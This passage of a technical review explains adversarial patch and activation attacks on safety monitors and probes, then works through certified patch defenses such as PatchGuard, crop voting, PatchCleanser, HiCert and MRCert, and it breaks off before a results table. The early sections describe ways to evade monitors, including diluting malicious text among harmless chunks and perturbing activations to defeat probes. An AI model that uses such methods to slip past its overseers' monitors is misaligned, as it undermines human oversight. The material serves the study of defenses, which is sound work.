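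The most successful attack surrounded a little malicious text with harmless text. With 100 harmless chunks, 8.7% of prompts got past the detector and 3.8% of attempts produced a harmful answer. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 1.4%, which its results contradict.) Averaging has the same dilution problem here as in the chest X-rays, and weighting by similarity can make it worse. Suppose 99 harmless chunks have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.4 to a single malicious chunk. The malicious chunk's weight is 0.4 and each harmless chunk's is about 0.796, so the malicious chunk contributes 0.4/79.2, or 0.5%, of the weighted average, compared with 1% of a plain average.

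Yet the similarity weights did best in a comparison of pooling methods on ordinary malicious prompts. They let none of the attacks through, while a plain average let through 1.5% and maximum pooling let through 5.4%. A pooling rule that performs best on known attacks may still be a poor choice against someone who exploits the rule.

The low success rates are evidence of robustness, but they come from particular attacks, and a better attack might succeed more often. The detector also uses CLIP's features rather than those of the model it protects. A probe on the protected model's own activations would rely on the same features that produce the harmful answer, which could make it harder or easier to evade the probe while still getting that answer.

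### Changing the internal state directly

Some researchers alter the network's internal activations directly instead of changing the input. This gives the attacker more freedom than a patch does in one respect, because the altered activations need not correspond to any real input. But it can also give the attacker much less freedom if the test allows only small changes to the activations.

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, tested a probe in an image generator. The generator starts from random noise and removes it in steps, working on a compressed version of the picture called a latent. At regular intervals, the probe predicts whether the finished picture will be unsafe. A small convolutional network computes local features from an estimate of the noise-free latent, then averages them over all positions. A second small network turns the average into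 a score. A separate component uses the score to set how strongly to steer the generator away from unsafe content.

Without an attack, the probe had an AUC (which the paper calls AUROC) of 0.96 and missed 4% of unsafe cases. Han and Lee then changed the latent partway through generation, with three increasingly demanding goals:

| Goal of the change | AUC | Missed unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Make the final picture unsafe | 0.91 | 9% |
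| Make it unsafe and lower the probe's scores | 0.87 | 13% |
| Make it unsafe despite the probe and the steering together | 0.83 | 17% |

The probe stayed useful even when the attack targeted it, although its misses more than quadrupled. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can use average pooling without collapsing under attack. But the attack was weak in that the total change to the latent could have a length of at most 0.1. At the standard resolution of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the generator in this experiment, the latent has 16,384 entries and a typical length of about 128 while it is still noisy, so the allowed change was less than a thousandth of the latent's length. A patch attacker faces no such limit within the patch, and an average handles a single extreme local value badly.

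A test from November 2026 had a much more dramatic outcome. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined scores for four families of open-weight language models. Each score is the predicted probability that a request is harmful minus the predicted probability that the model will refuse it. A high score should therefore flag a harmful request that the model is about to answer.

The researchers changed the activations used to compute the scores, in 20 small steps and within a fixed limit. Before the change, the AUC was 0.63 to 0.70 in three tests on Llama, 0.57 in one on Gemma, 0.40 to 0.43 in three on Qwen3 and 0.39 to 0.43 in three on Mistral. Afterwards it was 0.000 in all ten, so every safe example scored higher than every unsafe one. Even with the smallest limit they tried, a tenth of the activation's length, the AUC fell to 0.002 or less. Changes designed against one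 probe also lowered the AUC of another probe at the same layer by 27 to 50 percentage points in all six cases where a second probe was available.

Six of the ten scores had an AUC below 0.5 before the attack, so they already ranked examples worse than guessing. The same paper describes a better probe, trained separately to predict unsafe answers, with an AUC of 0.983 on Llama. The attack did not target that probe, so the fall to zero does not show that a good monitor would fail equally badly. The attack also used the correct label of every example to push unsafe scores down and safe scores up. An AUC of zero therefore reflects both missed detections and false alarms, and a real attacker might have no reason to cause both.

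Geometry explains why small activation changes can have a large effect on a probe's score. The linear probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gives the feature h = (1, 0.5) a score of 1. The shortest move that lowers this score to 0 is straight against w, to (0.6, 0.7). This move is 40% of h's length, but real activation vectors have thousands of entries, and most of their length usually lies in directions that don't affect the probe's score. A much smaller relative change can therefore be enough.

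This calculation does not show that an input can produce the feature (0.6, 0.7). A language model's activations must come from actual token sequences, and its layers constrain how those activations vary together. A patch attacker has even fewer options, because most of the input must stay the same. The request would also have to remain harmful after the change. Li, Yang and colleagues kept the model's original answer and its label fixed while altering the activations, so they did not test whether the model would still have given that answer. They describe their experiment as a test of direct access to activations, not of attacks through text.

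### How much of the weakness carries over

These experiments show that local changes can alter the features that monitors use, and that pooling does not reliably prevent this. One patch shifted a robot model's mean activations enough to trigger a probe, and one token changed a language model's most active dictionary features. In image generation, a patch also caused missed detections. At least some monitors built on pooled features therefore do have the weakness seen in classifiers.

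Bailey and colleagues showed that an attack can keep a probe on a language model's activations from flagging unsafe behavior while that behavior continues. It is still an inference that a patch in an image could do the same. The robot study comes closest, but its patches raised the probe's score as a side effect of disrupting the robot, and the researchers did not try to lower it. Qi and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that disrupting the robot while lowering the probe's score would be harder than fooling a classifier alone.

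The role of pooling is also partly inferred, because none of these studies optimized a patch against monitors that differed only in their pooling rule. A failure could come from the pooling, from contamination spreading widely through the features, or from a probe that had learned a superficial cue such as texture. The remedies differ, since a safer pooling rule would not fix a badly trained probe.

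This uncertainty is about how often attacks would succeed in practice, not whether the monitors have a guarantee. If a monitor takes a plain mean of unbounded local scores, a single contaminated feature could change its decision, so the arithmetic in the previous section rules out a certificate based on counting contaminated features. The probes that survived their tests have no certificate either.

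## How do certified defenses prove that no patch can change the answer?

The failure of uncertified patch defenses led to certified ones. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) retested two methods that clean up a picture before a network classifies it. One of them, Local Gradient Smoothing, dampens regions where pixel values change sharply, as they tend to inside a patch. Against a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, networks with this defense classified 78% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When the attack took the smoothing into account, accuracy dropped to 14%. With the other defense, it fell from 56% to 13%. The researchers then built what they describe as the first certified defense against patches.

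Researchers have found three ways to account for every possible patch without trying them all. The first is to calculate how far any patch could push each activation. The second is to build a network in which a patch reaches only a few local predictions, and combine those predictions cautiously. The third is to hide one part of the picture after another, so that at least one of the hidden parts contains the whole patch.

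### Pushing bounds through the layers

Chiang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the network with a range. If the defender knows where the patch is, each pixel under it gets a range from 0 to 1, because it could have any brightness, while the range for every other pixel contains only its actual value. The defender then calculates a range for every activation in the first layer, uses those to calculate ranges for the second, and continues to the output.

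For a linear layer z = Wx + b, let c be the midpoints of the input ranges and d half their widths. The output ranges are

Wc + b ± |W|d,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The absolute values appear because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction raises (or lowers) the output most. Many networks follow each linear layer with the function max(0, z), which never falls as z rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

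At the output, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no patch at that location can change the answer. Similarly, no patch there can change a monitor's answer if the whole range of its score lies on one side of the threshold τ. The defender repeats the calculation for every location, which is 784 times for a 5×5-pixel patch in a 32×32-pixel picture.

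These ranges are correct but often much too wide. Let p be a pixel under the patch and q a pixel outside it with the value 0.6. Suppose two activations are h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p, and the monitor's score is h₁ − h₂. The score is 0.6 whatever the patch contains, so a monitor with τ = 0 always raises the alarm. But h₁ ranges from 0.6 to 1.6 and h₂ from 0 to 1, so the calculated range of the score is −0.4 to 1.6, and the proof fails. The calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could reach their extremes independently, although both depend on p. In a deep network, this excess width builds up from layer to layer.

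Chiang and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by penalizing the network during training according to its worst-case scores instead of its ordinary ones. This takes a lot of computation, because each training picture needs a calculation for every patch location. Training a small network against all locations of a 5 by 5 patch took about 46 hours of GPU time, while training against ten random locations took under an hour. The shortcut does not weaken the certificate, since the final check still covers every location, but fewer pictures pass it. Even with the shortcut, the largest network had only five layers. The method needs no particular architecture, but in practice it has worked only for small networks and small pictures. Zhou and colleagues say later research moved to other methods because of this difficulty in scaling.

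### Robust masking and the attacker's dilemma

If a network has small receptive fields, a defender can bound a patch's effect without following it through every layer. A patch of width p can contaminate at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ local features per side, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is its stride. All other features are identical in the clean and attacked images. The defender then has to pool the features so that the contaminated ones cannot decide the result.

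PatchGuard does this with a rule that Xiang and colleagues call robust masking. The network gives each position a score for each class, and the defense sets negative scores to zero so that an attacker can't cancel all the evidence for the correct class with one hugely negative value. For each class separately, the defense slides a window over the feature map that is as large as the area a patch can contaminate. It finds where the window contains the most evidence for that class, deletes everything inside it, and adds up the rest. The defense then predicts the class with the largest sum.

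Here is an example with five positions in a row, two classes, and a patch that contaminates one position. The picture shows a dog.

| Class | Local scores | Sum | Sum after deleting the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4, 5, 3, 4, 4 | 20 | 15 |
| Cat | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the patch contaminates the second position. With ordinary addition, an attacker could set the cat score there to 100 and win. Under robust masking, the defense deletes the 100, and the cat's sum is 4. The attacker could try to avoid deletion with a score of 2, but the defense then deletes one of the two 2s, and the sum is again 4. The proof works because a large value is deleted and a small one gains the attacker little.

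Let t be the evidence for a wrong class outside the contaminated window, e the evidence that the attacker places inside it, and e′ the evidence in the window that the defense deletes. After the deletion, the evidence for that class sums to t + e − e′. The defense always deletes the window with the most evidence, so e′ is at least e, and the attacker cannot raise the sum above t.

The attacker can also lower the correct class's score. Let t now be the evidence for that class outside the contaminated window, and let M be the most of that evidence that any single window could contain. The deleted window holds at most e from inside the contaminated window and at most M from outside it, so the remaining sum is at least t + e − (e + M) = t − M. In the example, erasing the dog's 5 leaves t = 15. The largest remaining score is 4, so M = 4 and the dog keeps at least 11, more than the cat's maximum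 of 4.

A certificate requires this comparison to favor the correct class over every wrong class at every position of the contaminated window. In the example, the dog keeps at least 11 and the cat gets at most 4 wherever the patch is, so the picture has a certificate. All these numbers come from a single run of the network on the clean picture. In the earlier BagNet-17 example, the window has 441 possible positions.

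PatchGuard also has an optional threshold T, which is 0 by default. It deletes a class's strongest window only if that window holds more than a share T of the class's evidence. A higher T avoids some unnecessary deletions but lets an attacker add evidence up to that share. The limit on a wrong class's evidence rises from t to t/(1 − T), so T = 0.2 raises the limit by 25%.

Robust masking resembles a trimmed mean, except that it deletes one contiguous block of features instead of the highest values wherever they are. This suits patches because the features a patch contaminates lie side by side. It does not work for ResNet-50, where the deleted block would cover the whole feature map.

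### Counting votes from small crops

A defender can also guarantee small receptive fields by showing the network only a small part of the picture at a time. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this idea. The name refers to randomized smoothing, an older family of methods that classify many random variations of an input and give guarantees that hold with high probability. Levine and Feizi's version classifies every crop in a fixed set, so its guarantee does not depend on chance.

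Crops are often vertical strips. The defense blanks out everything except a strip b pixels wide, classifies what is left, and repeats this for every starting position, letting strips wrap around the edge. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 crops, and each crop casts one vote for a class. The defense outputs the class with the most votes.

A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most Δ = m + b − 1 strips. This is the formula for contaminated features again, with a stride of 1 and the strip as the receptive field. The attacker may control the votes of those Δ strips but cannot affect any others. At worst, all Δ votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. If the original lead is larger than 2Δ, the winner cannot change.

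With strips of 19 pixels and a patch of 32, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 100 votes. Suppose 165 crops vote for "dog", 40 for "cat" and the rest for other classes, which gives "dog" a lead of 125. The worst possible attack moves 50 votes from "dog" to "cat". "Dog" still wins by 115 to 90, so the picture is certified. If the original votes are 150 for "dog" and 60 for "cat", the lead is only 90, and the same attack could make "cat" win by 110 to 100. The picture then gets no certificate, even though "dog" wins clearly without an attack. With only two possible answers, as in a monitor, at least 163 of the 224 crops would have to agree for a certificate.

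Crops can also be square blocks. *Filtered-ViT*, a 2025 paper on medical images, gives the share of blocks that a patch can touch as (m + s − 1)² divided by the number of pixels in the image, where m is the width of the patch and s is the width of the block. A block 65 pixels wide covers about as much of the image as a strip 19 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch touches a smaller share of these blocks (18%) than of these strips (22%), but the defense has to classify 50,176 blocks instead of 224 strips.

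The weak point of this method is that a network must recognize an object from a narrow strip of the image. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues used vision transformers because they classify such crops more accurately than convolutional networks of similar size. On a whole image, a single attention layer would spread a patch's influence to every token, so the defense runs the transformer separately on each crop and discards tokens that lie completely outside it. A strip 19 pixels wide touches at most 42 of the 196 tokens, and attention mixes only those, so a patch elsewhere in the image cannot affect that crop's classification. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on the kind of network that classifies the crops.

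### A set of masks that must hide the patch

Small receptive fields and small crops both reduce accuracy, because no part of the network processes the whole object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead gives the classifier nearly the whole picture and hides only a region just large enough to contain the patch. It works with any classifier, including one in which every feature depends on every pixel.

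The defender does not know where the patch is, so the defense needs a covering mask set, in which at least one mask hides each allowed patch completely. Trying every position would require tens of thousands of masks, but slightly larger masks allow bigger steps. Along one side of the picture, let the patch be p pixels wide and let successive masks start s pixels apart. Masks of width

m = p + s − 1

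are enough. To see why, take a patch that starts at pixel a, and the last mask that starts at or before a. That mask starts at most s − 1 pixels earlier. The patch therefore ends at most (s − 1) + p pixels after the mask's start, which is exactly the mask's width. A final mask flush with the edge covers any patches that remain.

For a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide and six masks per side, the step between masks is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide. The full set has 36 square masks. Using fewer masks would save computation, but each would have to be larger and would hide more of the object.

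One of the 36 masked pictures is now certain to be free of the patch, but the defender still has to find out which. The defender cannot rely on the most common prediction, because the patch may be visible in most of the pictures, and trusting a prediction that differs from the rest is not safe either.

A smaller case, with a picture of nine pixels in a row and a patch of two pixels, shows the difficulty. Four masks of three pixels form a covering set: A hides pixels 1 to 3, B hides 3 to 5, C hides 5 to 7, and D hides 7 to 9. Suppose the predictions under A, B, C and D are cat, cat, dog and cat. The picture might show a dog, with a patch on pixels 6 and 7 that only C hides completely. It might also show a cat, with a patch on pixels 1 and 2 that only A hides and that makes the prediction under C "dog". The four predictions are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these predictions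 can be right in both.

### Double masking

PatchCleanser resolves the ambiguity with a second round of masks:

1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, add every mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these two-mask predictions agree, return their label.
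3. If no mask passes that test, return the most common label from the first round.

According to the theorem, if the classifier labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks, this procedure returns the correct label for every patched version of the picture. The pairs include each mask combined with itself, which is the same as using it once.

The proof rests on one observation. Let x be the clean picture, x′ the patched one, and H a mask that hides the patch. Since x and x′ differ only under the patch, they become identical once H is in place, and they stay identical if the defender adds another mask. Everything the classifier does with H in place is therefore something the defender has already checked on the clean picture. Three facts follow:

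- In the first round, the prediction under H is correct.
- Whatever the first mask is, adding H as the second mask gives a correct prediction.
- If H is the first mask, the prediction is correct under every second mask.

The procedure can return a label at each of its three steps, so the proof checks each of them.

At step 1, all the first-round predictions agree. The prediction under H is one of them and is correct, so the label they agree on is correct.

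At step 2, all the two-mask predictions for some first mask agree. One of them used H as the second mask and is correct, so the label they agree on must be correct.

Suppose the procedure reaches step 3 and the most common label is wrong. The prediction under H is correct, so it differs from the most common label, and step 2 would have tested H. By the third fact, H would have passed that test, and the procedure would have stopped there. Since it reached step 3, the most common label must be correct.

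In the example with four masks, the picture shows a dog, the classifier answers "dog" under all ten possible pairs of masks on the clean picture, and the patch covers pixels 6 and 7. The attacker can choose any prediction for a picture that is not masked by C, including pictures with mask D, which hides pixel 7 but leaves pixel 6 visible. Suppose the attacker tries to confuse the procedure by using two wrong labels.

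| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C | Second mask D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fox | fox | **dog** | fox |
| B | fox | cat | **dog** | cat |
| C | **dog** | **dog** | **dog** | **dog** |
| D | fox | cat | **dog** | cat |

The attacker cannot change the bold entries. The diagonal, where both masks are the same, gives the first-round predictions: fox, cat, dog and cat. They disagree, and the most common label is "cat", so step 2 tests masks A and C. The row for A contains three foxes and a dog, so A fails. The row for C contains only dogs, so the procedure returns "dog".

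The attacker cannot do better with other choices. A wrong label could pass step 2 only if it filled an entire row, but every row has "dog" in column C. It could pass step 3 only if the attacker made row C inconsistent, and the attacker cannot change that row. The same table also covers the cat with a patch under A, where row C would contain "cat" in column A. The "dog" under C would then fail the test, and the procedure would return "cat".

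To certify a picture, the defender classifies the clean version under every pair of masks, without having to construct a patch. A set of k masks gives k(k + 1)/2 pairs, or 666 for 36 masks. If the classifier gets any of these wrong, the picture can't be certified.

*CertVLA* (2026) extends the idea from labels to robot models that predict movements. Because two predicted movements are rarely identical, it checks whether predictions agree within a calibrated threshold. It accepts the prediction under one mask only if that prediction agrees this closely with the prediction under every possible pairing of that mask with a second one.

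### What training can change

Double masking works with any classifier, but an ordinary classifier may fail the two-mask condition on almost every picture. The traffic-sign experiment from the first section is an extreme case. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* traces the failures to masks that cover the middle of the sign. A single mask near the border caused errors on about 3% of pictures, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike when their digits are hidden. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

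Training on partly hidden pictures makes such errors less common. PatchCleanser used Cutout, which blanks out random squares. Saha and colleagues' Greedy Cutout (2023) instead searches for masks that are especially harmful to the classifier being trained. The mask-aware training in the traffic-sign study uses pairs of masks from the defense's own set. Half the time, it draws one mask from the central 16 of the 36 positions, where errors are most common.

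None of these methods requires a new proof. The theorem holds for any classifier, however it was trained, and depends only on the classifier's predictions on the pairs of masks. After training, the defender checks all 666 pairs on the new classifier. If training went badly, fewer pictures pass the check, but those that pass still have a valid certificate. The certificate would become invalid only if the defender later changed the classifier or the masks without repeating the check.

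Training can, however, change what the classifier relies on. A network trained to identify speed limits with the digits hidden may learn to use whatever else distinguishes the training pictures, such as the border or the background, and a certificate would not reveal this.

### Can one round of masks be enough?

Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask to avoid the second round. Its masks overlap enough that each possible patch falls under k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. The defense classifies the picture once under each mask and counts the predictions for each label. If all the predictions agree, it returns that label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that the k pictures without a visible patch must have produced it. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

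This reasoning assumes that the attacker makes all the other predictions wrong. An attacker who controls every picture in which the patch is visible has better options. The paper's formula gives 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch and 48-pixel masks. Six of them hide the patch, and the attacker controls the predictions for the other 1,170. Suppose the picture shows a dog and all six patch-free predictions are correct.

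The attacker can leave one more prediction correct and change the remaining 1,169 to "cat". "Dog" then appears seven times, so no label appears exactly six times, and the defense returns the most common label, "cat". The attacker can also change exactly six predictions to "cat" and leave the other 1,164 alone. The defense then returns "cat" because it appears exactly six times, even though 1,170 predictions are "dog".

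A real attacker might find it hard to control so many predictions so precisely with one patch. But the first failure could happen by accident. Neighboring masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart, so many of them hide all but a thin strip of the patch, and the classifier may well be right under some of those too. In any case, a certificate has to rule out every attack its assumptions allow.

The paper's theorems leave this gap open because they show when a mask hides a patch and how many masks are needed to hide every patch k times, but do not address the counting rule. The dog and cat example suggests that a better counting rule would not help unless the patch-free pictures form a majority, because the same first-round predictions can otherwise come from pictures with different correct labels. Getting that majority would require masks that hide most of the picture, as in voting on small crops.

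One round of masks does support a weaker guarantee, certified detection rather than certified recovery. If the classifier is correct on the clean picture under every mask, then any patched version still yields at least one correct prediction. So if all the predictions agree, they are correct, and if they disagree, the defense can raise a warning. CertMask reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser's, but that accuracy should not count as certified recovery without a proof of the counting rule.

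The second round is not the reason double masking can be slow. PatchCleanser describes a variant with the same guarantee whose number of predictions grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with some loss of clean accuracy. CertMask uses a single round, but with 1,176 masks it takes more predictions than double masking with 36 masks, which needs at most 666.

### Assumptions about the patch

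All these proofs need an upper limit on the size of the patch, but the effect of exceeding it differs between defenses. PatchCleanser loses its guarantee as soon as a patch exceeds the limit. With masks 64 pixels wide and 33 pixels apart, a patch of 33 pixels can start just before the second mask and end just after the first, so that neither hides it completely. PatchGuard likewise guarantees nothing once a patch contaminates more features than its window covers. Crop voting is more flexible, because the defender uses the patch size only when comparing the lead with 2Δ. The lead of 125 votes in the example is enough for any patch up to 44 pixels wide, without any change to the network or the crops. Setting a very generous limit requires larger masks or windows or, with crop voting, leaves fewer pictures with a large enough lead.

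Most of the proofs also assume a single patch. Two 32-pixel patches could touch 100 of the 224 strips, so crop voting would require a lead of more than 200 votes. In double masking, hiding both patches takes two masks, so the proof needs a pair of masks wherever it previously used one. Zhou and colleagues explain that recovery then depends on predictions under four masks at once. For a set of 36 masks, the number of different masked pictures to check rises from 666 to 66,711.

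The shape of the patch matters as well as its area. Chiang and colleagues point out that a certificate for a square covers every smaller shape that fits inside it, but a long thin patch may not fit. A strip of 128 by 8 pixels has the same area as a square of 32 by 32. It can touch 146 of the 224 vertical crops if it lies horizontally, and then no lead could be large enough, but only 26 if it stands upright, about half as many as the square. Even a square sticker needs a larger allowance if an attacker can rotate it, since a 32-pixel square is about 45 pixels wide at 45 degrees. PatchCleanser can handle a list of allowed shapes if its mask set covers each one at every position.

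## What does a certificate promise once the system is running?

Certifying a picture by double masking requires the clean version and the correct label. A test set supplies both, but a running system receives unlabeled pictures that an attacker may already have patched. If a defense has a certified accuracy of 60%, it gets 60% of the test pictures right whatever the patch, but an operator cannot tell whether a new picture is one that it would get right whatever the patch.

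How much an operator can conclude depends on the kind of guarantee. Let x be a clean picture, A(x) the set of all versions that an attacker can reach with one allowed patch, and g(x) the system's answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*, define the two kinds as follows:

- Certified recovery: g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ in A(x).
- Certified detection: for every x′ in A(x), if g(x′) differs from g(x), the system issues a warning.

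With recovery, a patch cannot change the answer. With detection it can, but not silently.

### One round of masks and a warning

Detection needs only one round of masks. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) classifies the whole picture, then classifies it again under each mask in a covering set. It returns the answer for the whole picture and warns if any masked copy gives a different one.

The guarantee holds for a clean picture if the whole picture and all its masked copies get the same answer. If a patch then changes the answer for the whole picture, the copy whose mask hides the patch still gets the original answer, and the disagreement triggers a warning.

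This guarantee does not limit unnecessary warnings. An attacker who cannot change the answer without a warning can still force a warning by changing the prediction on one masked copy. If every warning stops a robot or calls a person, one sticker can cause constant interruptions. Adding double masking to the detector does not help, because double masking starts its second round only when the first-round predictions disagree, and the detector warns about that same disagreement. Zhou and colleagues point out that the label double masking recovers would therefore always come with a warning, even when the label is right.

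A monitor that treats every warning as an alarm has a one-sided guarantee. On a certified unsafe input, a patch can only leave the alarm on or trigger a warning, so the operator gets an alarm either way. But on a safe input, an attacker can cause a false alarm by triggering a warning.

### A guarantee against forced warnings

CrossCert runs two recovery defenses, double masking and voting on crops. It returns the label from double masking and warns if the two labels differ. If both defenses certify a clean picture with the same label, both return that label on every patched version, so no patch can trigger a warning. Zhou and colleagues call such a picture "certifiably unwavering".

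If only crop voting certifies the picture, a patch may make double masking give the wrong label, but the vote still gives the original label and the disagreement triggers a warning. This guarantee, called certified detection, requires that the two defenses agreed on the clean picture.

The full version of CrossCert also warns when double masking falls back on the most common first-round label. To prevent this warning on certified pictures, it tests every first-round mask in the second round, not just those whose labels differed from the majority. The mask that hides the patch is then always tested and passes, so the procedure never reaches the fallback.

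The unwavering share reached 44.7% on ImageNet, 52.5% on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and 78.8% on CIFAR-10. An attacker may still be able to force a warning on the other pictures, which make up more than half of ImageNet. The unwavering share cannot exceed the share certified by the weaker of the two defenses.

### When a masked copy is already wrong

The proof for detection assumes that the model makes the same prediction for every masked copy of the clean picture. Huang and colleagues give an example where it doesn't. For a clean picture of a mud turtle, only 69 of 122 predictions were "mud turtle", and the other 53 were "terrapin". After an attack, all 122 were "terrapin", and the detector accepted the wrong answer without a warning. The mask that hid the patch did not reveal the attack, because the prediction with that mask was already wrong before the attack.

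In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard masking detector with 32-pixel patches. The attack succeeded on almost all the uncertified ImageNet pictures, those with at least one misclassified masked copy, and on more than a quarter of the uncertified traffic signs. On ImageNet, a missing certificate therefore usually meant a real weakness, not just a proof too coarse to certify the picture.

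Their remedy, HiCert, uses the classifier's confidence in each prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and a limit c:

- HiCert certifies a clean test picture if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below c.
- It warns about an input if any masked copy disagrees with the whole picture or has a confidence below c.

Suppose a patched picture gets a wrong answer and a mask H hides the patch. Under H, the patched and clean pictures get the same label and confidence. If that label is right, it disagrees with the wrong answer, so HiCert warns. If the label is wrong, its confidence is below c, so HiCert also warns. In the turtle example, HiCert would have caught the attack if the confidence of all 53 "terrapin" predictions on the clean picture had been below c.

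The same proof covers pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any patch. PatchCensor is designed to detect changes in the classifier's answer, so it doesn't guarantee detection when an attacker keeps an existing wrong answer. HiCert is designed to detect wrong answers instead. Earlier detectors with this aim required the classifier to give the right label under every mask. Only one of the 8,751 ImageNet pictures that the classifier got wrong met that requirement.

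The table compares a standard detector with HiCert at c = 0.8, on clean ImageNet images with certificates against 32-pixel patches. The classifier alone classifies 82.5% of them correctly.

| | Standard detector | HiCert |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer and certified | 69.3% | 82.0% |
| Right answer, certified and no warning | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Warnings among correctly classified pictures | 16.0% | 48.6% |
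| No warning among misclassified pictures | 37.9% | 6.1% |

HiCert certifies nearly every picture that the classifier gets right, but it also warns about almost half of them. With c = 1, it would certify every picture because it would warn about all of them. Certified accuracy for detection therefore means little without the rate of false warnings. The extra warnings may still be worthwhile where a missed attack does much more harm than an interruption. In one ImageNet test with actual attacks, HiCert caught all the harmful patches for 94% of the pictures, compared with 67% for the standard detector.

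### From the received picture back to the clean one

If a detector raises no alert on an input, that proves nothing about that input. When all 122 predictions are "terrapin", the picture may show a terrapin or a mud turtle with a patch. Recovery can give a proof for a single input because of an observation in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022), which studied networks that label every pixel.

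If the received picture x′ differs from the clean picture x only under one patch, then changing that patch in x′ can restore x. So x belongs to A(x′), the set of pictures reachable from x′. Proving that the system's answer is the same for everything in A(x′) therefore proves that g(x) = g(x′), without access to x. Yatsura and colleagues note that this does not work for detection, because a detection proof also needs the predictions on the clean picture.

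With crop voting, the system only has to check the lead on the picture it receives. In the earlier example, a certificate required a lead of more than 100, and the worst attack moved 50 votes and left "dog" ahead by 115 to 90. The answer is still right, but the system cannot certify it because the lead is only 25. If "dog" had led by 215 to 5 on the clean picture, it would still lead by 165 to 55 after the attack, and the system could certify the answer because the lead would be 110.

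In general, the clean lead must exceed 200, the same lead needed to withstand two patches, because a certificate for x′ has to allow for one more patch on a picture that may already contain one. Nobody can list all the patched pictures a system might receive, so Yatsura and colleagues propose testing clean pictures against two patches instead. The share that passes is a lower bound on the share of clean pictures whose patched versions would all receive a certificate.

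### Why double masking loses its certificate

Zhou and colleagues proved in *MRCert* that standard masking defenses cannot certify an attacked picture in this way. The correct label is unknown at run time, so the defense instead checks whether the prediction for the whole picture matches the prediction under every pair of masks.

Suppose a clean picture passes this check with the label "dog", and a patch then makes the classifier label the whole picture "cat". Some mask H hides the patch, so the prediction under H is still "dog". The predictions for the whole picture and the copy under H now differ, so the check fails. It fails in the same way for every patch that fools the classifier on a certified picture.

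Double masking still returns "dog", as its theorem guarantees. But the operator receives no certificate with the answer, and cannot tell it apart from a wrong answer on a picture that never had a certificate. Adding more masks to the same check would not help, because the copy under H would still get a different label from the whole picture.

### Three masks for clean pictures, four for patched ones

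MRCert gets around this by using different tests for pictures that look clean and pictures that look patched. It returns a label at the first step that succeeds:

1. If the predictions under all pairs of masks match the prediction for the whole picture, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two masks join it, and return that prediction.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose prediction stays the same when any two masks join it, and return that prediction.
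4. Otherwise, return the label for the whole picture.

Masks may repeat, so each test also covers smaller numbers of masks. The label comes with a certificate if the received picture meets either of these conditions:

- Three-mask condition: the prediction under every choice of three masks matches the prediction for the whole picture.
- Four-mask condition: some mask M gives a prediction that stays the same when any three masks join it.

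If a patched version of a certified picture fools the classifier, it cannot meet the three-mask condition, for the reason just given, but it can meet the four-mask condition if M hides the patch.

To prove that the four-mask condition is enough, let z be the received picture and "dog" the prediction under M. Let w be any picture that differs from z by one patch, and let H be a mask that hides this difference. With M and H both in place, w and z are identical. The prediction for w under M and H is therefore "dog", and it stays "dog" when any two masks join them. The answer for w must then be "dog" at whichever step MRCert returns it:

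- At step 1, all pairs agree with the whole picture, and M with H is one of those pairs.
- At step 2, the prediction under the successful mask stays the same when M and H join it, and with M and H in place the prediction is "dog".
- At step 3, the same argument applies to the successful pair. At least one pair succeeds, namely M with H, so MRCert never reaches step 4.

This holds for every w in A(z), including z itself. If z contains at most one allowed patch, the clean original is also in A(z), so the system would have given it the same answer. The proof for the three-mask condition is similar, but only H has to join the other masks, so three are enough.

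MRCert also has a round-trip certificate, which a defender computes on a clean picture before deployment. It requires the same prediction for the unmasked picture and for the picture under every choice of four masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the mask that hides it satisfies the four-mask condition, because adding any three more masks produces a masked picture that the defender has already checked. Every patched version therefore gets both the original answer and a certificate. With the researchers' network, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

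### Certificates on patched pictures

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a masking defense that uses the standard check, by attacking 500 ImageNet pictures. For each picture, they optimized patches from 80 random starting points and kept the worst result. The table gives percentages, and its last row, adversarial certified accuracy, counts only the patched pictures that fooled the undefended classifier.

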